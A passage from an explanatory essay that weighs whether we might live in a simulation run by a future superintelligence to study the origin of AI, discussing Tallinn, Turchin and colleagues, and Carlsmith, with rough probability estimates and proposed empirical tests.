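That reply works only if the event was an obvious choice in advance. A physicist in 1945 could have argued that simulators would be fascinated by nuclear weapons, and a missionary could have said the same about the spread of a religion. Suppose there are 1,000 such groups, each with an equally good story about why simulators would concentrate on it. Dividing the original 0.1 per cent among them leaves one in a million for the story about AI. The evidence in the example would then raise that to only about 50 per cent.

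Tallinn's supporters can answer that the stories aren't equally good. Only a superintelligence could run these simulations, and a superintelligence has a particular reason to care where superintelligences come from. This is a fair point, but the argument then depends on the motives for origin simulation, which are also uncertain.

Something other than simulation might also explain our position. A commenter on the post suggested that paperclip maximisers may spread so quickly that they leave no room for new life. Most people like us would then live in universes where something destroys civilisations before they can build such machines. Anyone who wondered about their place in history would probably be living shortly before that happened. This would predict much the same observations as Tallinn's search, but a different outcome.

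### Evidence from a world in doubt

All of these calculations use facts about the world we see, such as how many people have lived and how fast computers have improved. If we live in a simulation, those facts may be true only inside it. Turchin and colleagues discuss this circularity problem and reply that the objection already supposes we are in a simulation, so it can't show that we aren't. But they accept that it casts doubt on what we think we know about the simulators, including their computers, their ethics and whether they are related to us.

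Carlsmith distinguishes versions of the simulation argument that rely on empirical assumptions, such as how much computing power advanced civilisations have, from versions that don't. He thinks the second kind are better and have force of their own, though they lead to further complications. He also notes that simulation arguments raise problems for the standard scientific picture of the world, including the belief that we live early in the history of a civilisation that may one day fill much of the universe.

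Starting from the ordinary picture raises a related problem. If you woke up as a human beside a trustworthy sign saying that someone had created nine simulated squid-people and one human who isn't simulated, you would know you were the human because you have no tentacles, even though the simulated people outnumber the real one. Similarly, if our descendants build a searcher that varies its own past, its simulated laboratories will choose different training orders, and the people in them will read different newspapers. If the ordinary picture is true, nobody in those histories sees exactly what we see, so we can tell that we aren't among them. The searcher might also try to reproduce the actual past, but it would probably get many details wrong because records had been lost.

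This seems too easy a way to escape the simulation argument. We didn't know beforehand which newspapers would be the real ones, and people in the altered histories could reason in the same way about theirs. It is better to ask why we should believe a picture in which our newspapers belong to the original history rather than a similar picture in which someone else's searcher is simulating them. Nothing in the newspapers is evidence for one picture over the other, so the answer depends on how likely each seemed before we looked. We can't work that out from the number of simulations in our own future.

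An origin simulation would mislead its residents less than most other kinds. To learn from its past, a searcher needs its simulated world to have realistic physics, computers and people, so the residents' evidence about these would be fairly reliable. But we could trust our own evidence for that reason only if we already knew what our simulation was for.

### What kind of simulation, and when it would end

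Turchin and colleagues propose a "universal simulation argument" that is meant to depend less on our own future. They argue that we are probably in a simulation unless simulators are extremely rare everywhere, and that its creators need not be human descendants. An alien civilisation might simulate many possible species to work out why it has met no others. If humanity died out or banned ancestor simulations, that would prevent only the simulations our descendants might have run.

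They then ask which kinds of simulation would be most common. As a general rule, they argue that of all the worlds that could produce a given observation, those that take the least computation should dominate. This favours simple simulations centred on one person. They also expect many simulations that bring back the dead and many that recreate the first AGI's origin.

The rule only partly supports the origin hypothesis. A simulation centred on one person would take little computation, but it couldn't show how thousands of people's decisions combine to produce an AI. An origin search needs more detail, so it would be common only if searchers had enough reason to run it many times. If the forecast about one-person simulations is right, most of the people around the central character may not be conscious, and far fewer people may suffer than the size of the simulated population suggests.

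They also consider whether a simulated mind should count for less because it uses less energy. If the chance of being a given mind is proportional to the energy it uses, and each simulation uses a millionth as much energy as a brain, a billion simulations would still outweigh one brain by a thousand to one. This way of counting minds is speculative, and it would defeat the simulation argument only if simulations were fairly few or extremely efficient.

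Turchin and colleagues expect a simulation to stop once it has served its purpose. A simulation of AGI's origin would therefore end soon after the AGI appeared, or after a catastrophe that prevented it. They think all the most probable types of simulation, except those that bring back the dead, are at risk of ending within a few hundred years, and perhaps much sooner. A searcher worried about dangerous candidates might stop the simulation just before the AI appeared, in which case the simulated people would never see the AI they were building.

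To roughly estimate the risk, suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that we live in a simulation, a 50 per cent chance that such a simulation is about the origin of AI, and a 90 per cent chance that the simulators would stop it when the AI arrived. The chance that everyone's life ends this way is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 9 per cent. The first two figures are guesses, and different guesses could make the result a hundred times smaller.

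People inside a simulation might cause it to end sooner by discovering that they are in one. Turchin and colleagues describe an experiment on computer memory, where radiation sometimes flips bits. If the flips came from radiation striking the simulators' computer, moving a machine underground in our world should make no difference. But the error rate fell sharply in a shielded bunker, so the radiation seems to come from our world. They also report Preston Greene's argument that such tests aren't worth running, because most will find nothing and a successful one could spoil the simulation as a historical reconstruction and lead its owners to stop it.

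Turchin and colleagues think undeniable glitches could lead to a shutdown but philosophical speculation wouldn't. That seems reasonable for a searcher, because people in its own history also wondered whether they lived in a simulation, and an accurate replay would have to include such people.
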